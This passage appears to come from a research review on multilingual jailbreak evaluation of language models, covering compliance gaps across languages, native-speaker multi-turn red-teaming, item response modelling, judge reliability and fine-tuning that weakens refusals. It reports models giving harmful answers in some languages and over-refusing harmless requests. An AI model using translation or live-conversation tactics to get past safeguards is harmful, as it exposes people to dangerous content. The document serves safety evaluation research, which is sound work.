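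The worst-language figure depends on which languages the test includes, and MultiJail has only three that Deng and colleagues classed as low-resource. The figure also tends to fall as a test adds languages, so it is not comparable between a test of ten languages and a test of 50.

A low share of safe answers also does not necessarily mean that the model complied. Salamanca and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. For Swahili requests, 91% of Qwen3-4B's answers were invalid and 7% were unsafe. That leaves about 2% safe, which makes Swahili its worst language by this measure. Ministral-3-3B's Swahili answers were 44% invalid and 37% unsafe, which leaves about 19% safe. Ministral therefore gave a larger share of safe answers in Swahili than Qwen, but it also complied about five times as often.

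Few of Qwen3-4B's Swahili answers made sense, and most of those were unsafe, so its 7% compliance rate doesn't show that its safeguards work in Swahili either. The rate could rise steeply if the model learned to write better Swahili without learning to refuse in it.

Tiny Aya did well by any of these measures, with 94% safe answers in Swahili. However, its developers ran the comparison themselves and used Command A, a larger Cohere model, as the judge. Command A had also helped to write Tiny Aya's training answers, under instructions to keep them safe and helpful, so it may favour a model trained to its own standard of safety. Tiny Aya also wrongly refused 10.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an English test of over-refusal, compared with 4.0% or less for the other companies' models. Salamanca and colleagues did not run that test in Swahili, so part of the 94% could be over-refusal.

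MultiJail has faults too, even though native speakers translated it. Zhang and colleagues traced some of its most extreme results to severe mistranslations.

### Models that comply less because they understand less

Like Qwen3-32B, Aya 101, an older multilingual model from Cohere, looked safer in Yoruba because it understood so little of the language. Anyanwu and colleagues found that its compliance rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, a larger difference than Qwen3-32B's. It showed understanding of only 28% of the Yoruba requests, and the researchers attributed the lower compliance to this rather than to stronger safeguards.

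The same model can have a positive gap in one language and a negative gap in another. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English but 12 points higher in Nigerian Pidgin. Qwen3-32B's rate was 15 points higher in Pidgin than in English. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so a model trained mainly on English can follow much of it. Compliance may therefore be highest in languages that a model understands fairly well but in which it has had little safety training.

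Yong, Menghini and Bach offered a similar explanation for GPT-4, arguing that the model had learned enough Zulu to answer but that its safety training had not carried over to Zulu. If so, the gap should grow as models get better at a language, then shrink once developers teach them to refuse in it. The difference between Zulu and Hmong fits the first half of that prediction, but two languages are weak evidence. The explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that 22 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, provided those models understood the low-resource languages badly.

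### Differences between current open models

Large compliance gaps are not inevitable. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on the same translated requests. The table gives compliance rates for six of the models in six of the languages:

| Language | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 31B | Llama 70B | Apertus 70B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 3.0% |
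| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 25.8% |

Compliance rates depended more on the model than on the language in these tests. In Bengali they ranged from 0.2% to 25.1% across models, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in all six languages. Gemma complied most often in Basque, Llama in Bengali and Olmo in Albanian, so a developer who tested only one or two low-resource languages could easily miss the one in which their model complies most. Resource level predicted the rates poorly, since Llama complied more often in Chinese than in Albanian, and Olmo more often in Arabic than in Amharic.

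Larger models were not reliably safer. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger version complied with 18.2% of requests in Bengali and 19.9% in Bulgarian, compared with 9.2% and 10.1% for the smaller one. In Armenian, the larger version complied less often, at 15.1% compared with 17.7%. A larger model may understand more of a request in a language where its refusals are still weak, but these rates alone are not enough to confirm that.

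Governments have also begun to run such tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages and covered five categories of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest area, especially outside English. Judge models' labels differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is among the best-resourced languages, so plentiful data does not guarantee accurate automatic labels.

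### From a gap to its cause

A careful test of a released model can show that a gap exists between languages and how large it is on a given set of requests. The cause is harder to find, because weak safety training, the model's poor understanding of a language, bad translations and an unreliable judge can all change the measured rates of refusal and compliance. Yong, Menghini and Bach acknowledged that they had shown how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but not why. OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned the languages they tested.

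Comparing two releases also doesn't show why the share of safe answers changed. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that share rose from 1.6% to 53.7% in the worst language. The number of supported languages and dialects also rose, from 119 to 201, and the developer may have changed the safety training. The newer model might refuse more often or just write fewer invalid answers.

The same difficulty applies to fine-tuning. A test of a released model gives only the starting rates, C₀, which poorly predict the effects of further training. For instance, training on harmless Hindi data widened Gemma-3-1B's negative gap because the model's refusals weakened more in English than in Hindi.

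## Red-teaming by native speakers

Most tests of released models sent one translated request at a time and had another model label the answer. Native speakers can phrase requests the way people talk, and can reply when the model hedges or misinterprets the request. They also know of harms that an English test set leaves out, and can judge whether an answer in their language would actually help someone do damage. Studies usually introduce several of these changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one adds.

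The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between language weaknesses and cultural ones. A model has a language weakness if a change of language, dialect or script makes it behave less safely. It has a cultural weakness if it misses harms that depend on local laws, institutions or norms.

### Scripts and live testers in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University compared automated testing with testing by native speakers in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They tested commercial services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the results may not carry over to open-weight models.

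Single translated requests rarely worked. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili (Swahili). Conversations of several messages succeeded far more often. In the automated version, a program sent a machine-translated script message by message, whatever the model replied. In the human version, native speakers corrected the first message and then continued the conversation themselves, with the same goal and a limit of ten messages. The table gives the share of conversations that produced harmful content, along with the compliance gap under each method:

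| Language | Automated | Native speakers | Rise in points | Gap, automated | Gap, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | – | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | −3.4 | +1.3 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | −10.4 | −24.7 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | −23.6 | −26.3 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | −27.0 | −30.0 |

The average over all five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The unweighted average of the native speakers' column is 72.1%, and the published 75.8% is probably higher because Afrikaans contributed the most conversations. The relative increases calculated from the table are 27% in isiXhosa and 26% in isiZulu, somewhat smaller than those given in the paper's conclusion.

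Marx and Dunaiski concluded that poor translation, rather than stronger safeguards, had lowered the automated rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu. That may be right, since the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in those languages. But the English rate rose by 15.3 points, more than the rate in either language, even though English needed no translation. Live conversation alone could therefore explain the rise in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only the Afrikaans rate rose more than the English one, and Afrikaans had the best machine translations.

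The native-speaker and automated results also seem to cover different sets of models. Native speakers tested three models, but the automated percentages match whole numbers of conversations only if they cover all seven models in the study, with 55 conversations each. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven overall, the automated rate in Kiswahili would be 65.8%, slightly higher than the native speaker's.

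The results also depended heavily on who did the testing. There was one tester for Kiswahili and three for each of the other languages. The three isiZulu testers had success rates ranging from 29% to 79%, so a different three could easily have produced a different average. The testers also judged whether their own conversations had succeeded.

The negative gaps also need some caution because the scripts came from conversations that had already worked in English, which gave English an advantage.

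### The joint exercise led by Singapore

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the government exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, but the paper labels them A and B in the results and doesn't identify which is which.

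The full set for a language had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some languages had only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations and labelled the answers, and their labels overrode the judge model's.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The share of unacceptable answers is not quite a compliance rate, because some prompts were harmless and some answers could be unacceptable only because they were irrelevant.

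These averages hide larger differences between types of harm. The Japanese team found that jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team examined 127 cases where the outcome differed between the two languages because the answers themselves differed. In 98 of these the attempt succeeded only in Korean, and in 29 only in English, a split too uneven to be due to chance. In French, the average difference from English was about one point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts.

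Native speakers also caught many unacceptable answers that a judge model missed. Of 400 Japanese answers from one model, human reviewers marked 81 as unacceptable (20.3%). The judge marked only 41 (10.3%), all among those 81. For the other model, reviewers marked 30 answers as unacceptable and the judge marked 11. Across languages, reviewers and the judge disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often, so the real disagreement could be larger.

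The judge also made mistakes on refusals, usually missing those that didn't come at the start of an answer. Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. A low automated refusal rate in Farsi could therefore be partly due to missed refusals.

Some prompts stopped being harmful when the setting changed. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the reviewer assessed the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese, and one replied entirely in English to half of the prompts.

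### Harms that start in the local language

Researchers can ask native speakers to write test prompts instead of translating an English set. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid people to do this in eight languages, which produced the Aya red-teaming prompts. The prompt writers also translated their prompts into English without Google Translate and labelled each harm as global, meaning that people anywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning that it depends on a particular culture, history or way of speaking. In an example from the guidelines, a mother asks how to raise her "little monkey" to be healthy. The phrase is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian, so the label should be local.

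| Language | Prompts | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 51% | 49% |
| French | 813 | 55% | 45% |
| English | 987 | 58% | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 65% | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 66% | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 74% | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 76% | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 81% | 19% |

About a third of the 7,419 prompts concern local harms. The low share in Arabic isn't evidence that Arabic speakers face fewer local harms, because the writers chose their own examples and, according to the guidelines, many of them had mislabelled which prompts were local.

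The published results imply that GPT-4 judged about 26% of answers to local prompts and 36% of answers to global ones as harmful for Aya 23 8B, an open-weight Cohere model, before the team's safety training. Local prompts could have been less effective, or GPT-4 could have failed to recognise local harms. Native speakers who labelled a sample of answers rated 56.7% as harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. But people and GPT-4 ranked the original model and three safety-trained versions in the same order. A judge like this may be good enough to tell which version of a model is safer, even if the harm rates it reports are far too low.

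*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* makes a broader case for native speakers, arguing that automated red-teaming can search a fixed list of harms very efficiently but can't reveal that the list is incomplete. The studies here only partly test that claim, because Marx and Dunaiski gave their testers goals from English conversations and the Aya writers worked from nine categories that the researchers had chosen. A challenge organised by a Singapore government agency, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, came closer to testing it. More than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, and the exercise identified several cultural blind spots. But there was no automated search for the same stereotypes, so nobody knows how many a program would have missed.

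### Separating language from setting

A prompt that a native speaker adapts to local conditions differs from the English original in both language and setting. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, varied the two separately. Their team, from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, prepared 1,235 adversarial tasks on national security and public safety. Of these, 565 had no local references and needed only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 mentioned specific institutions, people or places, and native Korean speakers helped prepare four versions of each:

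| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | original | Korean names and institutions, in English |
| **Korean** | direct translation | Korean names and institutions, in Korean |

The outcome was a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how much harmful content an answer contains. Three judge models checked each answer against as many as seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. An answer that met only the last of three criteria weighted 1, 2 and 3 would score 3/6, or 50. A safe refusal scored 0. With S as a model's average score, the two effects are:

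Language effect = S(English) − S(Korean), on the tasks without local references

Setting effect = ½ × {[S(English, US) − S(English, Korea)] + [S(Korean, US) − S(Korean, Korea)]}

Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching from a US setting to a Korean one lowered it by about 4. For two models, both Korean-made, the drop from English to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the US one. Translating the US prompts without adapting them would have overstated the effect of language for those two.

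The lower Korean scores may reflect the translated prompts rather than better safeguards in Korean. Red-teamers had refined the original prompts against mainly US models, and translation may have made them less effective. Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. Compliance then averaged 9.6%. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five international open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, complied 6.0 points more often. Results for the four Korean-made models were mixed.

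The international open models looked safer in Korean than in English when tested with elaborate prompts, but less safe when tested with plain ones. A compliance gap always depends on the style of prompt, and prompts perfected in English are likely to work better in English. Part of the lower Korean risk score also came from general caution, since the models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases at about twice the English rate.

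The setting effect may not hold for other kinds of prompt either. Lee and colleagues point out that in CAGE, another Korean test, culturally adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE covers broader types of harm and uses prompts written by a language model.

### Costs and comparability

It is hard to separate a model's behaviour from a reviewer's habits when a study has only one or two reviewers per language. In the Singapore-led exercise, one person did all the Farsi labelling. The four reviewers for Korean often disagreed, and sometimes changed their own minds on a second reading. More reviewers would help, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that tests on weapons or cyberattacks require native fluency and technical expertise, and few people have both. Each extra translator or annotation platform also adds a way for dangerous material to leak.

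The work also exposes people to large amounts of harmful text. Contributors to *ROK-FORTRESS* could choose whether to handle sensitive content and had access to wellness resources. Judge models could spare people some of this reading, but they need checking in each language. The panel of judge models that performed best on the original English prompts had an accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 on those prompts and 0.75 on Korean prompts with a Korean setting.

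Natural, locally relevant prompts are also harder to compare across languages. A Hindi writer and a French writer may produce prompts of different severity, so a model's compliance rates may differ because of the prompts rather than the language. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore made a second test set by machine-translating the English prompts into the other languages. This set allows comparison on the same prompts but reintroduces the weaknesses of translation.

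The mismatch matters less for studies of fine-tuning. Researchers can give a model the same Hindi prompts before and after training, and the change in compliance is valid for Hindi even if no English prompts match them. They still can't say whether fine-tuning affected Hindi more than English, because how much compliance can rise depends on how hard or mild the prompts are. Live conversations are harder to reuse because a tester who adapts to each reply will never have quite the same conversation with the fine-tuned model.

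## Separating weak safety from bad translation, hard prompts and faulty judges

A compliance rate combines the effects of weak safeguards, bad translations, unusually hard prompts and faulty judges. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing.

An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. If many students answer the same questions, examiners can estimate ability and difficulty separately. Here each model is a student, each prompt is a question, and a safe answer counts as a correct one.

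### The item response model

For model j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | how safely model j behaves in English |
| δ_jL | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) model j is in language L than in English |
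| β_i | how hard prompt i is to answer safely in English |
| γ_L | how much harder language L makes every prompt, for every model |
| τ_iL | the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L, beyond γ_L |
| a_i | how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose that a prompt has a = 2 and β = 0.5, and that a model with θ = 1.5 receives it in English and in two other languages:

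| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's safety, θ + δ | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 |
| Prompt's difficulty, β + γ + τ | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Safety minus difficulty | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(safe) | 88% | 50% | 50% |

The model is equally likely to comply in A and B, but for different reasons. In A, the largest cause is specific to this prompt, such as a bad translation. Repairing it so that τ fell to zero would raise the chance of a safe answer to 73%. In B, the prompt needs no repair, so the developer would have to make the model itself safer in that language.

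One answer can't show which cause is responsible, so the method looks for patterns across many models and prompts. The fit lowers a model's δ when that model does badly on many prompts in a language, and raises a prompt's τ when many models do badly on that prompt. When every model does badly on every prompt in a language, the cause is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues interpret γ as the difficulty of processing the language, but all the developers could also have neglected safety training in that language. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't distinguish these explanations.

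### Anchor prompts

A similar problem affects γ and τ. If γ for Swahili fell by 0.3 and every prompt's τ in Swahili rose by 0.3, the predictions would again stay the same. The method therefore needs anchor prompts, which are about equally hard in every language after accounting for the language's general effect. Their τ is held near zero, and the other prompts are measured relative to them.

A standard selection procedure found no prompt that behaved alike in all ten languages, so Zhang and colleagues used a looser one. They kept prompts that drew safe answers between 5% and 95% of the time, measured how much each prompt's behaviour differed between English and every other language, and chose the 40 with the smallest average difference. For the other 275 prompts, the fit pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

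They tested this procedure on simulated data with known answers. In a simulation resembling the real data, with gaps in a quarter of the prompts, 9% of the chosen anchors were faulty, compared with 25% for a random choice. But when half of the prompts were equally harder outside English, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than chance. The method could therefore select damaged prompts as anchors if translation made a large share of prompts harder in the same way. The estimated gaps in the real data went in both directions (59% positive and 41% negative), which is reassuring, but those estimates depend on the anchors.

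### Higher compliance in English

The data came from 61 configurations of models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. The configurations are not independent, because they came from only 16 models, each run at up to four temperatures. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded them, and the team counted a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 as safe.

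Compliance was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, the compliance rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, complying most in Swahili or Javanese.

The people who wrote the prompts in English may have chosen wording that works best in that language. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should affect every model family. They also found that 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English on XSafety, a separate test set. However, eight Grok configurations did worst in English only on the original prompts, and eight GPT configurations did so only on XSafety, so which models show the pattern depends partly on the prompts.

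Zhang and colleagues class all five families as closed and did not test open-source models because of the cost. That their findings apply to open-weight models is therefore an inference, and other studies give it mixed support. Before any fine-tuning, the three smallest models that Hawkins and colleagues tested were 12 to 41 points more compliant in English than in either Portuguese or Hindi. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to about 3% of MultiJail's English prompts and 42% of its Swahili prompts.

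In low-resource languages, more prompts also got a mix of safe and unsafe answers across repeated attempts. English had the fewest such prompts. A test with one answer per prompt is therefore noisier in Swahili than in English, even with the same number of prompts.

The item response model predicted results well for a language left out of the fit. It scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a prediction from each model's average scored 0.701. For a left-out model family, it scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 for a simple table of how often the other families answered each prompt safely in each language. Someone about to test a new family of open-weight models may therefore learn as much from that table as from the item response model.

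As in the 79-language test, the rankings shifted, with 43% of configurations moving at least ten places when ranked by θ instead of by compliance rate. This is partly because θ describes behaviour in English. When the team ranked each language separately, using θ + δ, the two methods gave very similar rankings.

### Errors and harmless requests in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in a test set whose makers had used native translators. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the translations.

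Across all prompts, though, automatic translation quality scores had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, which means they explained about 1% of its variation. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, which could make the link look weaker than it is, but those ratings correlated with τ even less (−0.01).

A correlation can be low even when a few errors are very large. The 50 rated prompts with the highest τ included six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Models probably answered such requests because they no longer looked harmful, so the prompts came out of the fit as hard to refuse.

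The hot-wiring prompt accounts for the five highest values of τ in the dataset. It also affects the broader claim that gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 highest values, the 18 for theft average 4.0, but at least eight of these come from the hot-wiring prompt. The remaining ten average about 2.1, slightly less than the average for discrimination. The evidence for theft therefore comes mostly from this prompt, while the average for weapons, 2.7, does not depend on it.

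Some prompts with high τ had perfect translations. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. These mismatches are a plausible cause of the high τ, but the sample is small.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original English prompts (14.3%) as harmless or mostly harmless from their wording. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing to answer it is over-refusal, but counts as a safe answer. The ratings had no significant correlation with τ, so ambiguous prompts don't seem to explain the differences between languages, but they do make the absolute rates harder to interpret.

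### Refusal or incomprehension

Grok may have complied less often outside English because it understood less. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller GPT model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the prompt. It found them in about 2% of answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Leaving those answers out changed each compliance rate by less than one percentage point, and compliance in English stayed 6 to 10 points higher than in the other three languages. The check would miss refusals made because a prompt looked strange, since it counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding.

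Small open-weight models give a very different result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested models that could fetch a web page containing help with a harmful request, and asked each model to summarise, in English, the aim of the request. Four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the aims when the request was in English, but only 10% to 48% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

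An automated audit of these models' non-harmful answers classified 70% as refusals in English, 44% in Swahili and 23% in Lao. Most of the rest were unusable. In the two larger open-weight models, refusals were the most common category in every language. No human checked the audit's labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Nawal and colleagues then excluded requests about copyright and split the rest by whether the small models had understood them in the lower-resource language. The rate of harmful answers was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other language for requests the models understood, and 63.8% and 53.7% for those they did not. For models of this size, low compliance in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence that safeguards work.

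### How reliable the judges are

The item response model has no term for a judge's mistakes. If a judge is too harsh on one language, its errors end up in γ or δ, and if it misreads one prompt, they end up in τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.2 with two human evaluators on 300 answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

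One evaluator gave the same safe-or-unsafe label as GPT-5.2 on 96.6% of answers. Because most answers were safe, chance would produce about 79.5% agreement. Correcting for this gives κ = (0.966 − 0.795)/(1 − 0.795) = 0.83. The other evaluator's kappa was 0.80. Both evaluators helped write the paper. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the team relied on Google Translate for the other languages, so the near-perfect agreement with GPT-5.2 in Swahili is less convincing.

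On a larger set of 9,450 answers, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint kappa of 0.75, ranging from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. Even with this level of agreement, the choice of judge can change a low compliance rate considerably. Using Claude as the judge instead of GPT-5.2 raised GPT-4o mini's measured compliance rate from 6.6% to 9.7%.

The judges disagreed more often on the 100 prompts with the highest τ (18%) than on the rest (10%), but the overall correlation between τ and disagreement was only 0.10. Judge disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain most of the prompt-specific gap. Errors that all three judges share would not show up in this comparison.

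Other tests found both similar and lower agreement with people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which used only the labels safe and unsafe, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reported an average of 0.63 across South Asian languages, but it used four labels, including "ambiguous", and this harder task probably explains part of the difference. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), both judge models agreed with people more closely on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe.

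Native speakers don't agree perfectly either. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports agreement between them on a similar scale of 0.86 for English and 0.70 for Bengali. A judge model cannot match all native speakers when they disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### Translating answers before judging

Hawkins and colleagues had their judge read English translations of the answers because they expected that even imperfect translations would show whether a model had complied.

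That expectation seems safer for well-resourced languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared judgments of original and translated answers and found little difference in high- and mid-resource languages, but a slightly different pattern in Zulu. Nawal and colleagues found that 72.4% to 94.7% of answers in four lower-resource languages kept the same label after translation.

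Those changes can partly cancel out in an average. In a separate experiment covering Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, Nawal and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 57.4% from the original answers and 56.3% from their translations. Translating the answers may therefore have little effect on the overall rate, but it could make comparisons of individual prompts much less accurate.

Judging the original text is not necessarily more accurate than judging a translation. In preliminary tests for *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, it was more accurate. But in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), where judge models compared the quality of answers, changing only the language flipped 10% to 14% of verdicts. A judge's reliability also varies by task, even in English. The judge that Al Sahili and colleagues used agreed with the existing labels on only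 88.7% of English prompts. They point out that telling judge errors from translation errors requires human labels.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and if the tests measure those quantities accurately. The paper calls these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

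One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same mismatch arises when someone compares the share of requests GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four languages (79%) with the share it complied with in English (1%).

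Harmless prompts and faulty judges are failures of measurement validity. For the judge, let c be the true compliance rate, s the share of compliant answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate a researcher should expect to observe is:

observed rate = s × c + f × (1 − c)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly comply half of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed compliance rates are 60% and 46%. The judge labels a share s of true compliances and a share f of refusals as compliance, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for one system and s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the other. If the two systems were one model answering in two languages, the researcher would report a 14-point gap that does not exist. Researchers therefore need to report s and f for each language, even when the judge is equally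 accurate in both. They can then also calculate the true compliance rate, c = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

The formula also shows why a comparison before and after fine-tuning is more robust. If s and f stay the same, subtracting the earlier rate from the later one gives (s − f) times the true change, and the false gap disappears. In the example, s − f is 0.6 for both languages, so a true rise of 20 points would appear as 12 in either. However, the judge's error rates, and so s and f, may change if fine-tuning changes the kinds of answers the model gives, for instance by making more of them garbled.

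*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises the argument for not measuring how much evidence is missing, and sets out to calculate how much evidence a single test can provide when failures are rare. This calculation matters most for well-protected models, where a few extra failures can double the compliance rate.

### Repeatability after fine-tuning

Even a perfect judge would give different results for two models fine-tuned the same way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 saved versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained adapters on two general English datasets without safety questions, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. All tests used the 440 English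 prompts of SORRY-Bench.

Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama's compliance rate after four passes was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, although the data and settings were identical. When the team tested each model five times, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Llama's average compliance was also higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but temperature made no noticeable difference for Mistral.

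Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same harmless questions. Compliance then rose far less than it did after training on the human-written answers. This suggests that most of the loss of refusals comes from the content or style of the training data rather than from training an adapter in itself.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) varied both the prompts and the judge, and found that either choice could also change the apparent effect of fine-tuning.

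Fraser and colleagues worked only in English, so their results don't show whether runs vary more in other languages. This is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues found less consistent answers in low-resource languages. In the extreme Llama case, a range of 9 points over five seeds implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 points between runs. Averaging three runs, as Hawkins and colleagues did, would then give a standard error of about 2 points, similar to the sampling error from using only 440 prompts.

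## Fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless English data can weaken a model's refusals in English. Fine-tuning open models to work in other languages, which many people do, may also carry a risk. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) reported in *Tongue-Tied* that harmless training on a new or even an invented language can weaken safety training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, treats that result as a warning to people who adapt models to African languages. Hawkins and colleagues then ran the most systematic experiment so far, keeping the content of the training data the same and changing its language.

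### Training data, models and tests

Hawkins and colleagues began with 1,000 harmless English examples, each with an instruction, a response and sometimes extra input. They released the data as SynthDolly, a name that suggests a synthetic version of Dolly, an open set of instructions and answers. A language model translated the examples into Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Danish, Greek, Tagalog and Irish.

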